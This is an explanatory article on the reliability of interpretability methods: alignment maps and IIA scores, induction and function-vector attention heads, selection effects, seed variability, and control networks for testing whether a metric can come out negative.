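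The map can't be chosen so freely when the base and the source are the same input. The coordinates stay at (17, 17, 17), so an invertible map must return the original activations, and the network produces its usual output. This is why the theorem requires a network that solves the task. But researchers usually draw the two inputs separately, so their tests include few swaps between identical inputs, and a network that fails the task can still get a high IIA.

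### Trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and measured IIA on new swaps. They compared rotations, direct swaps of neurons, and a flexible map made from a reversible neural network.

Their main experiment used the four-item task, where each item was a list of four numbers. The network was an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons, and its accuracy was above 99%. The flexible map was deeper than the network, with ten layers. They trained the maps on 1,280,000 swaps, more than the 1,048,576 examples used to train the network.

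With rotations, IIA for the two-step algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With the flexible map, it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who saw only the rotation results might conclude that the network computes left and right early and then combines them.

They then tried the flexible map on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about matching items. The best of five runs still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with 50% for a useless match.

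The second task used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. The model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

| Network | Rotation | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained MLP | much lower in the third layer | near-perfect in every layer |
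| Untrained MLP | lower than after training | over 80% at best |
| Trained Pythia, 410 million weights | close to perfect | near-perfect |
| Untrained Pythia, 410 million weights | far from perfect | near-perfect |

The largest Pythia model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer flexible map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including step zero. The models with 31 and 70 million weights never learned the task, but flexible maps aligned them with the algorithm too. The match for these small models was better before training than after.

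One algorithm did fail. It copies the first item into an intermediate variable and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA on the trained MLP stayed at about 50% with all three types of map, although the theorem implies that a nearly perfect map should exist.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues checked how well the flexible map fitted its own training swaps. It fitted more than 99% of the swaps in a training set of 1,000, but no more than 55% in a set of 1,280,000. The map was probably too small to store the information required to fit the larger set.

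The two-step algorithm requires less of the map, which only has to recover a yes-or-no value from each pair of items. To swap the first item, the map has to recover its exact numbers, which is difficult in the trained network. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same left and right values were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose values differed. The low score is therefore weak evidence against the copying algorithm, since a larger map might have reversed the conclusion.

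### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the same problem by counting explanations. They trained MLPs on logical functions of a few inputs, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

A standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. At least two algorithms compute it:

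- Work out "A or B" and "A and B", then answer "true" if the first holds and the second does not.
- Work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then answer "true" if either holds.

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are true, for example, both intermediate values are true in the first algorithm and false in the second.

Researchers can try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces that behaviour, and then interpreting what each component does. Or they can start from an algorithm and search for a place in the network that matches it.

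Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one XOR network that perfectly reproduced its behaviour. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, or roughly 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation in total. When they started from algorithms and looked for matches in the network, they found 159 minimal matches with perfect IIA. These matches involved several algorithms, and the same algorithm could match the network in more than one place.

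These matches did not need a flexible map that could store answers, so restricting the map would not necessarily remove the ambiguity. However, the task provides few tests, because two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which give 16 ordered pairs of base and source for any one variable. A larger task would rule out more candidates, but a larger network would also contain more of them.

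Méloux and colleagues also examined networks with random weights that happened to compute a logical function. These had several valid explanations too, so training is not the source of the ambiguity. This result differs from the one for untrained Pythia models, where a high IIA is a false positive because the models cannot complete the sentences. A random network that computes XOR does so in some way, and an explanation of how may be correct.

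### Restricting the map in advance

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, which cannot store a table of answers. Most published work already uses rotations or other linear maps.

The Pythia results support this reply. During the largest model's training, IIA with a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while IIA with the eight-layer map was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally justify preferring the rotation on this basis. They also found cases where IIA with a rotation was higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn some of the task.

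A rotation can also create a causal path that the network never uses. Suppose that a layer contains two numbers, x and z:

- x is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", but the later layers ignore it.
- z is 0 for every input, but the later layers would respond if it changed.

The network computes its answer separately from x, as a number y that is also 1 or −1, and outputs "yes" when y + 2z is positive. Suppose the search chooses the diagonal direction, x + z. The base has (x, z) = (−1, 0), and the source has (1, 0). Moving the base along the diagonal until its x + z equals the source's gives (0, 1). The base has y = −1, so y + 2z is now −1 + 2 = 1, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes", as predicted. The opposite swap gives (0, −1) and changes "yes" to "no".

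The swap has activated z, which never varies in normal use, but IIA is 100%, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network takes its answer from this layer. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this type in 2024. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that these effects may result from particular ways of evaluating a match, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of a cause.

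*Parasite Features* (2026) tests how susceptible linear maps are to this problem. On harder tasks, rotations failed to find meaningful variables. Adding another linear transformation made the maps more powerful but also more likely to find false paths. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

So there may be no type of map simple enough to be safe and powerful enough to find everything. Restricting the map in advance is still useful if the researcher reports the restriction as an assumption about how networks store information. She can also report the score for maps of increasing complexity. In the largest Pythia model, one- and two-layer maps eventually aligned perfectly as training advanced, whereas the untrained model needed a deeper map. IIA alone doesn't show this difference because it doesn't measure how much computation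 the map does. A compact proof, by contrast, has to use less computation than running the model on every input.

### Testing on new inputs and new swaps

The usual precaution of keeping some swaps for testing is not enough. A map that stores answers should fail on cases it has not seen, but a map that has learned to compare items could pass if the test swaps come from the same distribution as the training swaps, as they did in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments.

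They also ran a harder test, using sentences that contained none of the names used to train the map. The map for the untrained Pythia model now failed, while the map for the trained one still worked. The paper's main text mentions only the failure, but the contrast is more useful because it shows that a flexible map can provide evidence if the test inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

A search can also fail on held-out cases. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in four-digit addition, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column's total reaches ten. The search used 1,024 pairs of problems to train a rotation and 256 to choose among three runs. Swapping the supposed carry produced the exact predicted answer for 1.6% of the 64 held-out pairs in one checkpoint and 12.5% in another.

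These low scores show that a restricted search can return a negative result, but they are weaker evidence that the model has no carry variable. The search did almost as badly on the pairs used to choose among runs (3.1% and 9.4%), so it never found a good match. It might have found one with more training pairs or a different type of map. Running the same search on a network known to compute carries would show whether it could have succeeded.

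Another check is whether a swap produces activations unlike any that occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures this distance and examines how it relates to IIA on unfamiliar inputs. A large distance is reason for suspicion, but a small one does not rule out a map that stores answers. If natural activations produce "yes" by a clear margin, any activations close enough to them also produce "yes". The map in the proof could therefore make every swap that should produce "yes" land very near natural activations that do.

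### The same search on control networks

As with SimAOU, a trained network's score means little if an untrained network scores just as high. On the largest Pythia model, only the rotation scored much higher after training than before, so only its score is evidence that training mattered.

The researcher has to repeat the whole search for each control network, because a map trained on one network would probably fail on another for uninteresting reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random controls are enough for a p-value below 5%, since the smallest value they can give is 1/21. It also criticises reporting IIA as a single number, since the result depends on a limited sample of swaps and often on a randomised search.

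To rule out a rival algorithm, the researcher has to run the same search with the rival and compare the two scores on swaps where the algorithms predict different answers. If both algorithms score close to 100%, the search cannot distinguish them.

A researcher can also fit the map to an algorithm whose predictions are random but fixed. If the map matches this algorithm on the trained network, it is memorising answers. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced this kind of control for probes in 2019, and Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied it to causal abstraction in 2024. The control needs no additional networks and directly measures how much the map can memorise.

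### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept several explanations of the same network if each is useful for prediction and control. They say that anyone who thinks the explanation must be unique will need stricter criteria than the field now uses. They also point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

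Prediction and control rule out some bad explanations. A map that fails on new names does not predict what the network will do, however high its IIA on familiar ones. But faithfulness alone is very easy to achieve. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as a faithful interpretation of itself, which is true but uninformative.

Two explanations can also be equally good for one purpose but not for another. If two separate circuits can each produce a behaviour, either one is enough to predict the network's answers. But an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know about both, because the second will still work after she disables the first. Similarly, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not show where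 the network represents each variable. Anyone who plans to edit one variable needs to know where it is represented.

Other researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, and that causal abstraction defines what implementing it means. The theorem is a serious problem for this view if the definition allows any map, because every algorithm for the task then satisfies the definition. These researchers can avoid this result by restricting the maps, but they must then show that the restriction reflects how networks store information. Those who accept several explanations don't have to show this, but they can no longer use a high IIA to claim that a network runs one algorithm and not another.

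## Induction heads: from an attention pattern to a claim about language models

A search for induction heads has far fewer candidates to consider than a search over alignment maps. Researchers score every attention head in a language model and select those with the highest scores. The heads are named after a simple rule: if token B followed token A earlier in the text, predict B when A appears again.

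Three claims about these heads need separate evidence. The first is that a head shows the attention pattern the rule requires. The second is that the head performs induction, meaning its output makes the model predict B. The third is that induction heads cause most of a language model's in-context learning. The first two are well supported in many models, but support for the third depends heavily on the model's size and on how "in-context learning" is defined.

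### The rule and the circuit

Suppose that a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and that "Mrs" appears again later. For simplicity, treat each word as one token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers can predict "Dursley":

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head stores the information that the token before it was "Mrs".
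2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with the information stored at each earlier position. The best match is at "Dursley", so it attends there.
3. The induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this. Its attention weights depend only on the two tokens the head compares, and "Dursley" alone carries no information about the word before it.

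Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2. In that circuit, the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position in the text. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to "Dursley". Both circuits produce the same attention pattern and prediction, so a score based on these cannot distinguish them.

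### What the two scores measure

Tracing a circuit through the weights is difficult in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads as heads that pass two behavioural tests on repeated sequences of random tokens.

The *prefix-matching score* measures where the head attends. The researchers generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured how much attention the head gave to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a version with 50 tokens and one repeat:

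score = (1/50) Σ_i attention from the second copy of token i to the first copy of token i + 1

A perfect head scores 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.014.

The random tokens act as a control. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Dursley" because it is a plausible next word, but in random text only the repetition makes one token a better guess than another.

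The *copying score* measures how much a head's output favors the token it attends to. The researchers converted the head's output directly into logits, kept only the increases, and calculated what share of them went to the attended token. They rescaled this share to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token's logit.

Neither the prefix-matching score nor the copying score is enough alone to identify an induction head. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads show the attention pattern but do not perform induction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives another reason to measure both. Its method for finding the training examples that promote induction heads worked less well when it relied on the attention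 pattern alone.

The copying score can also be too low because it ignores what later layers do with the head's output. One head that helped to translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers process its output further. They also mistakenly left a start-of-text token out of the copying test, which gave some heads unusually low scores.

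Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct test of the second claim in a comment published with the 2022 paper. His group replaced the attention of heads in two-layer transformers with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss survived. Attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

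### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues used their scores to argue for the third claim. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the model benefits from a longer context. They studied 34 transformers, each trained once, and removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. The small models had one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each, while the six full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion weights and only 14 or 15 checkpoints.

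They made six arguments:

1. Induction heads form during the same short period in which in-context learning improves sharply.
2. Changing the architecture so that induction heads can form more easily also makes in-context learning improve earlier.
3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Some induction heads in large models also translate or match abstract patterns, so they could contribute to more than literal copying.
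5. In small models, the weights show how the circuit works and why it should help with later tokens.
6. Small and large models behave alike on many measures, so they may use the same mechanism.

The researchers rated each argument separately. For the claim that induction heads cause the majority of in-context learning, their ratings were:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
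|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| 2. Changed architecture | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| 4. Abstract behaviour | none | none | plausibility |
| 5. Known mechanism | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| 6. Similarity across sizes | none | none | analogy |

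"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of heads in the full-scale models, so its case for those models depends mainly on timing. In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training.

The timing was much less precise in the large models than in the small ones because the full-scale checkpoints were saved at doubling intervals. One fell at 2.15 billion tokens, and in the four smaller full-scale models the next two fell at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one was inside the critical period. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that a coincidence among 15 checkpoints is weaker evidence.

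The 34 runs were also not fully independent, because all models trained on the same dataset received the same examples in the same order. Something unusual in the data at one point in training could have affected every run. The researchers partly ruled this out by training small models on a second dataset, where the same change occurred.

A common cause was harder to exclude. Models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together. The second argument addresses this with "smeared keys", which mix information from the previous token into each position:

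new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns the share s for each head. With this change, a single layer can perform induction without combining two heads. Unlike ordinary one-layer models, those with smeared keys developed in-context learning. But smeared keys make the previous token available to any mechanism that needs it, so this experiment does not show that induction specifically is responsible.

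The models also made a mistake that induction predicts. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During the critical period, a model got better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at predicting "Potter". This mistake is more informative than another correct prediction, but Olsson and colleagues present it as an anecdote from a single passage.

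Ablation gave the clearest results. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. A head's score did not always match the effect of removing it. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head largely undid the change in the model's predictions.

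### Function-vector heads

The 2022 measure of in-context learning covers anything that makes later text easier to predict. Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads also explain few-shot learning.

Their rival candidates were function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To score a head for this role, they:

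1. ran the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and averaged the head's output;
2. shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task;
3. replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1;
4. measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" studied 12 published models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model, it compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. However, the scores were related. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

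This correlation affects the ablation results. In the first test, removing induction heads damaged few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2% for the function-vector score. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. When Yin and Steinhardt instead spared the top induction heads, removing function-vector heads still caused large losses. They tested removals of 1% to 20% of heads. Removing either type had about the same effect in the smallest model, and the gap between their effects widened with model size.

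The result was reversed on the 2022 measure, which is how much a model benefits from a longer context. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this benefit more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The comparison favours function-vector heads because their score measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to score function-vector heads and 19 others to test the ablations, so the result does not come from reusing the same tasks. But a head chosen for its effect on some few-shot tasks is more likely to affect others than a head chosen for its attention pattern. The experiment gives good evidence that pure induction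 heads are not needed for most few-shot accuracy in the larger models. It gives weaker evidence about which algorithm the function-vector heads run, because their score measures an effect, not the steps that produce it.

### When a stronger signature does not help

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, to ordinary training text. They also tried reversed copies and a mixture of both. Within each model size, all versions used the same amount of computation, and they averaged the results over three seeds.

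In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion weights, the added sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but few-shot performance hardly changed. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on natural text did clearly better on 19 simple few-shot tasks. Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible does not make the model depend on it.

The two smaller sizes support this conclusion better than the largest. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on natural text also had higher induction peaks in its early layers, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with six in the version trained with forward copies. So the model with more induction activity performed better, as we would expect if induction heads helped.

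Sabry and Belz also removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads. For the models trained only on natural text, few-shot accuracy on the 19 tasks changed as follows, relative to the intact model:

| Model size | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% |
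| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% |

These losses are sizeable, and Sabry and Belz cite an earlier study by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova that found reductions of up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. But the random control for the smallest model improved accuracy by 17%, which Sabry and Belz attribute to noise or a regularising effect. A control that varies this much makes the 22.6% loss hard to interpret. Sabry and Belz also did not spare function-vector heads, so some of the loss could come from heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads.

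The models trained with copied sequences generally lost less when their top induction heads were removed. At 130 million weights, the forward-copy version lost only 4.9%. One possible reason is that other heads do the same work after the removal. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a related effect in a model with 160 million weights, where some induction heads became stronger when an intervention weakened others.

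### Whether one kind of head becomes the other

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction and function-vector scores across eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept improving as function-vector scores increased.

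Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be an intermediate stage in which a head learns to copy before developing into something more useful for few-shot tasks.

They also consider a second explanation, in which these heads continue to perform induction and add other functions. The induction score measures the share of attention that goes to one token, so it falls when a head starts attending to other tokens as well, even if the head can still perform induction. The ablations are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also affects performance. The stepping-stone account doesn't explain the function-vector heads that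 never had high induction scores.

The order of events does not show that one mechanism depends on the other. Function-vector scores rise late in every model, so there was less time for a function-vector head to turn into an induction head than for the reverse. To help test for dependence, Yin and Steinhardt propose suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

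### Picking the best of hundreds of heads

A model with more heads gives a researcher more chances to find a high score. Suppose that 1% of heads that do not perform induction still pass some threshold, and that they pass independently. The chance that at least one passes in a model with n such heads is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Model | Heads | Chance of at least one false pass | Rate per head needed to keep that chance at 5% |
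|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 48 | 38% | 0.11% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 144 | 76% | 0.036% |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 384 | 98% | 0.013% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 1,200 | over 99.9% | 0.004% |

A threshold that works well for one head is therefore nearly useless for the highest-scoring of 1,200. A prefix-matching score of 0.9 on random tokens is so far above 0.014 that luck is unlikely to explain it, but selection is a greater problem for weak scores and small ablation effects. If 1,000 heads have no effect on accuracy and the measurement error for each has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the largest apparent effect will be about 3.2 points.

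Selecting a fixed share of heads creates a different problem, because every network has a top 2%, including an untrained one. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in their smallest Pythia model and in Llama 2, but the procedure still labelled the top heads in both as function-vector heads. Sabry and Belz selected the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, which always meant one head because their layers had 12 to 24 heads. In the 1-billion-weight model trained on natural text, 18 of the 30 selected heads had the highest induction score in their layer even though that score was not positive.

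Scoring the chosen head again on new prompts removes the part of its first score that came from luck. In the example with 1,000 useless heads, the head that appeared to have an effect of 3.2 points would average zero on new prompts. Yin and Steinhardt do this for function-vector heads by using separate tasks for scoring and testing.

Testing on new prompts does not show how high a score has to be, so a researcher also needs a threshold from other models. She can record the highest head score in each of many control networks and set the threshold near the top of those values before scoring the model of interest. The controls can be untrained networks or ordinary one-layer transformers, which can learn from text but cannot build the two-head circuit. They need as many heads as the model of interest, since the highest score tends to rise with the number of heads.

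Reporting only the best head can also mislead when its score is real, because a model can contain a strong induction head without using it well enough to get the answer right. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) takes the highest prefix-matching score across all heads and finds that it can be high while accuracy on a related task remains low.

### Models that are trained only once

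Training a large language model is so expensive that developers usually do it once. Researchers can't tell from a single run how often the same training setup produces a given head. They can study training in smaller models that have public checkpoints and repeated runs.

The Pythia suite contains ten model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each. The developers saved checkpoints at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Induction heads form near step 1,000, where the checkpoints become widely spaced. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 too far apart to follow this change, so it retrained the 14-million-weight model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

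The original suite has one run for each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine more for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, bringing the total for those sizes to 50. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the training batches, so the runs are more independent than Olsson and colleagues' models, but researchers cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

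Training followed a similar course in most of these runs. Performance began to improve around step 1,000 at every size. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to induction heads because step 1,000 is about 2 billion tokens into training, close to when Olsson and colleagues saw these heads form. The match in timing is indirect evidence. Calculating the prefix-matching score for all 50 runs at these checkpoints would test the link.

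Runs with different seeds agreed less closely on individual answers. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore answer different questions correctly.

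Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights were outliers whose training loss jumped suddenly and whose final accuracy was unusual. A researcher who had only one run, chosen at random from the ten, would have had a 20% chance of studying an outlier, and no other runs to compare it with.

Other suites offer different compromises. MultiBERTs has 25 runs of BERT, an older type of language model, but intermediate checkpoints for only five of them. Another group released ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each. A third group trained ten models with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 architecture, but did not release the checkpoints.

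### What repeated runs show about attention heads

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies induction directly in a small two-layer model. In all four seeds, previous-token heads and induction heads played the expected roles as the model's internal structure developed. This supports the claim that the circuit commonly forms in that model, though four runs are too few to rule out fairly frequent exceptions.

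Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied attention heads of every kind. They trained 50 copies of most of their 26 architectures, and five copies of those the size of the smallest GPT-2. They measured a head's stability by comparing its attention pattern with those of all the heads in the same layer of another copy, taking the highest cosine similarity, and averaging this over the other copies. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth, a middle layer. Sabry and Belz found the strongest induction activity in middle layers.

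The 0.70 is hard to interpret by itself because taking the best match raises the score. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two unrelated patterns can't be below zero and may be well above it. Bali and colleagues confirmed that scores rose slightly when they allowed matches from any layer, because there were more candidates. They also found that heads in early and late layers resembled their neighbours more than heads in middle layers did. A head that resembles its neighbours is easier to match, which may explain part of the difference between layers.

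A network can have induction heads even when stability is low. Two copies might have equally good induction heads that attend differently on ordinary text or are in different layers. To find out whether a mechanism recurs, a researcher should test each copy for it in the same way, without requiring the heads to match.

Networks that perform induction may use different circuits to do it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes several thousand runs of a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, on a task that it can solve only by induction. Three circuits compete during training, and the initial weights affect which one wins. The winner is taken to be the circuit that gives the lowest loss when it is the only one kept. A prefix-matching score would show that induction had formed, but not which earlier layers supplied the information.

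### What a single run can support

A claim about one released model does not require other training runs. A researcher can show that a head in Llama 2 copies repeated sequences, test it on many new prompts, and measure how much worse the model performs without it. With saved checkpoints, she can also report when the head formed in that run. But one run shows only that the training recipe can produce such a head.

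Testing models of different sizes can partly substitute for repeating training runs. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads in all their models except the smallest, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain the overall result. The trend with size is less certain because each size comes from a single run, and the models belong to three families with different training data. Differences between runs or families could therefore look like an effect of size. Training a few more copies of the smaller models would show how much the results vary by chance.

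Using that variation to judge a larger model assumes that large models vary no more than small ones. This may not hold, because Bali and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers differed more between copies in deeper models. They also found that heads were much more stable when they trained the models with AdamW, which handles weight decay differently from Adam. An estimate from small models is therefore most useful when the large model was trained in the same way.

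## How to test whether a metric can come out negative

A metric can come out negative if the researcher has agreed in advance which scores would count against her claim, and some network she might have trained would get one of those scores. Many scores in the earlier cases do not meet these conditions, or meet them only for some networks. The reasons vary, and each needs its own check.

### Six ways to guarantee success

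| Why the score is bound to succeed | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture fixes it | Gradient symmetricity is 1 in any network that receives only the sum of its embeddings | Calculate the score for arbitrary weights |
| It uses the outcome it should explain | Restricted loss keeps the finished network's frequencies, so it has to fall by the end of training | Define the score before the outcome is known |
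| It is the best of many | The highest-scoring of 1,200 attention heads | Take the best of equally many in each control network |
| A flexible search fits it | Alignment maps that fit untrained language models | Repeat the whole search on control networks |
| Its default value has the algorithm's name | Random logits have a distance irrelevance of about 0.99, which counts as Clock | Calculate the score for noise |
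| The researcher reads every result as support | Damage after an ablation shows that a head matters, and no damage shows that other heads took over | Write down the refuting result first |

An ablation that does no damage is hard to interpret because networks often contain backup pathways, so other heads may have taken over. But if a researcher accepts that explanation whenever it is convenient, the ablation can't count against her claim. She can make it a test by predicting which heads will take over and then removing those too.

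A researcher can often work out by hand whether the architecture fixes a score, or whether a default value is labeled with the algorithm's name. The effect of a flexible search is harder to calculate, so the researcher usually has to measure it by running the search on networks that lack the algorithm. The effect of choosing the best of many candidates is between these two in difficulty, and in simple cases it has an exact formula.

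### The strongest frequency in pure noise

Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron in a network trained on addition modulo 113 follows a wave. She records the neuron's response to each of the 113 numbers and uses a Fourier transform to split the responses into 56 frequencies. Her score is the strongest frequency's share of the total power (the squared size of the waves, excluding the constant part).

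Now replace the responses with independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Each frequency holds 1/56 of the power on average, or 1.8%. The strongest one holds, on average:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/56) / 56 ≈ 4.61 / 56 ≈ 8.2%

The same formula gives the average length of the longest piece of a stick broken at 55 random points. In pure noise, the strongest frequency has about 4.6 times the power of the average one. The five strongest together hold about 30% of the power, compared with 9% for five frequencies chosen in advance.

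The threshold has to account for picking the strongest of 56 frequencies. A frequency named in advance holds more than 5.3% of the power in only 5% of noise samples, but the strongest of the 56 exceeds 5.3% in about 98% of them. Keeping false positives at 5% requires a threshold of 12%. Even then, about 25 neurons would pass in a layer of 500 that respond at random.

Automated circuit searches raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that these methods often scan many candidates and adjust their hypotheses along the way, so a single estimate from a fixed sample can mislead.

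### A procedure in five steps

1. Write down the value that would refute the claim, and any range that would leave it undecided. For the neuron, a share below 12% might count against a wave.
2. Derive the score's range from its formula, including its value for noise, for the claimed algorithm and for each rival. The neuron's score runs from 1.8%, when all frequencies are equally strong, to 100% for a pure wave, with noise at about 8%.
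3. Calculate the score on control networks, with the same inputs, settings and search as for the network under study.
4. Calculate it on positive controls, which are networks known to contain the algorithm. If these score low as well, a low score is not evidence against the claim.
5. Fix the threshold and test it on new training runs.

The second step can save a lot of computing. Clock and Pizza networks both represent numbers as waves, so neurons in both should score far above noise. The researcher can therefore predict, before training anything, that this score won't distinguish the two methods, although it may still help to show that waves are present.

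The fourth step can expose a threshold that is too strict. If a neuron has 10% of its power in a wave and the rest in noise, its strongest frequency will often fall below the 12% threshold. A researcher who tested only neurons with strong waves would miss this.

The order of the steps matters mainly because someone who has already seen the scores of the network and its controls can nearly always find a threshold that separates them.

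### What each control isolates

| Control | What it shares with the network under study | What a clearly higher score in the network under study supports |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | architecture and inputs | training raised the score |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | also a full course of training | learning the rule raised it, and memorising examples was not enough |
| Partly trained checkpoint | initial weights and early training | later training raised it |
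| Network that solves the task by a rival algorithm | architecture, training and accuracy | the score responds to the method |
| Matched random direction or component | the network itself and the type of intervention | the effect depends on what the researcher chose to change |

An untrained network is the easiest control to beat because it differs from a trained one in almost every way. It gets the answers wrong, its weights have different sizes, and its activations lack whatever structure training adds. Any of these differences could affect the metric's score. A higher score for the trained network therefore shows that training changed something that affects the metric, but not that this was the algorithm.

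The most informative control is a network that solves the same task with a different algorithm, because accuracy and the general effects of training can't explain a difference in score between the two networks. If both score equally high, the metric cannot identify the algorithm, even if untrained networks score low. Networks trained on addition modulo 53 weakened the evidence for cosets in this way.

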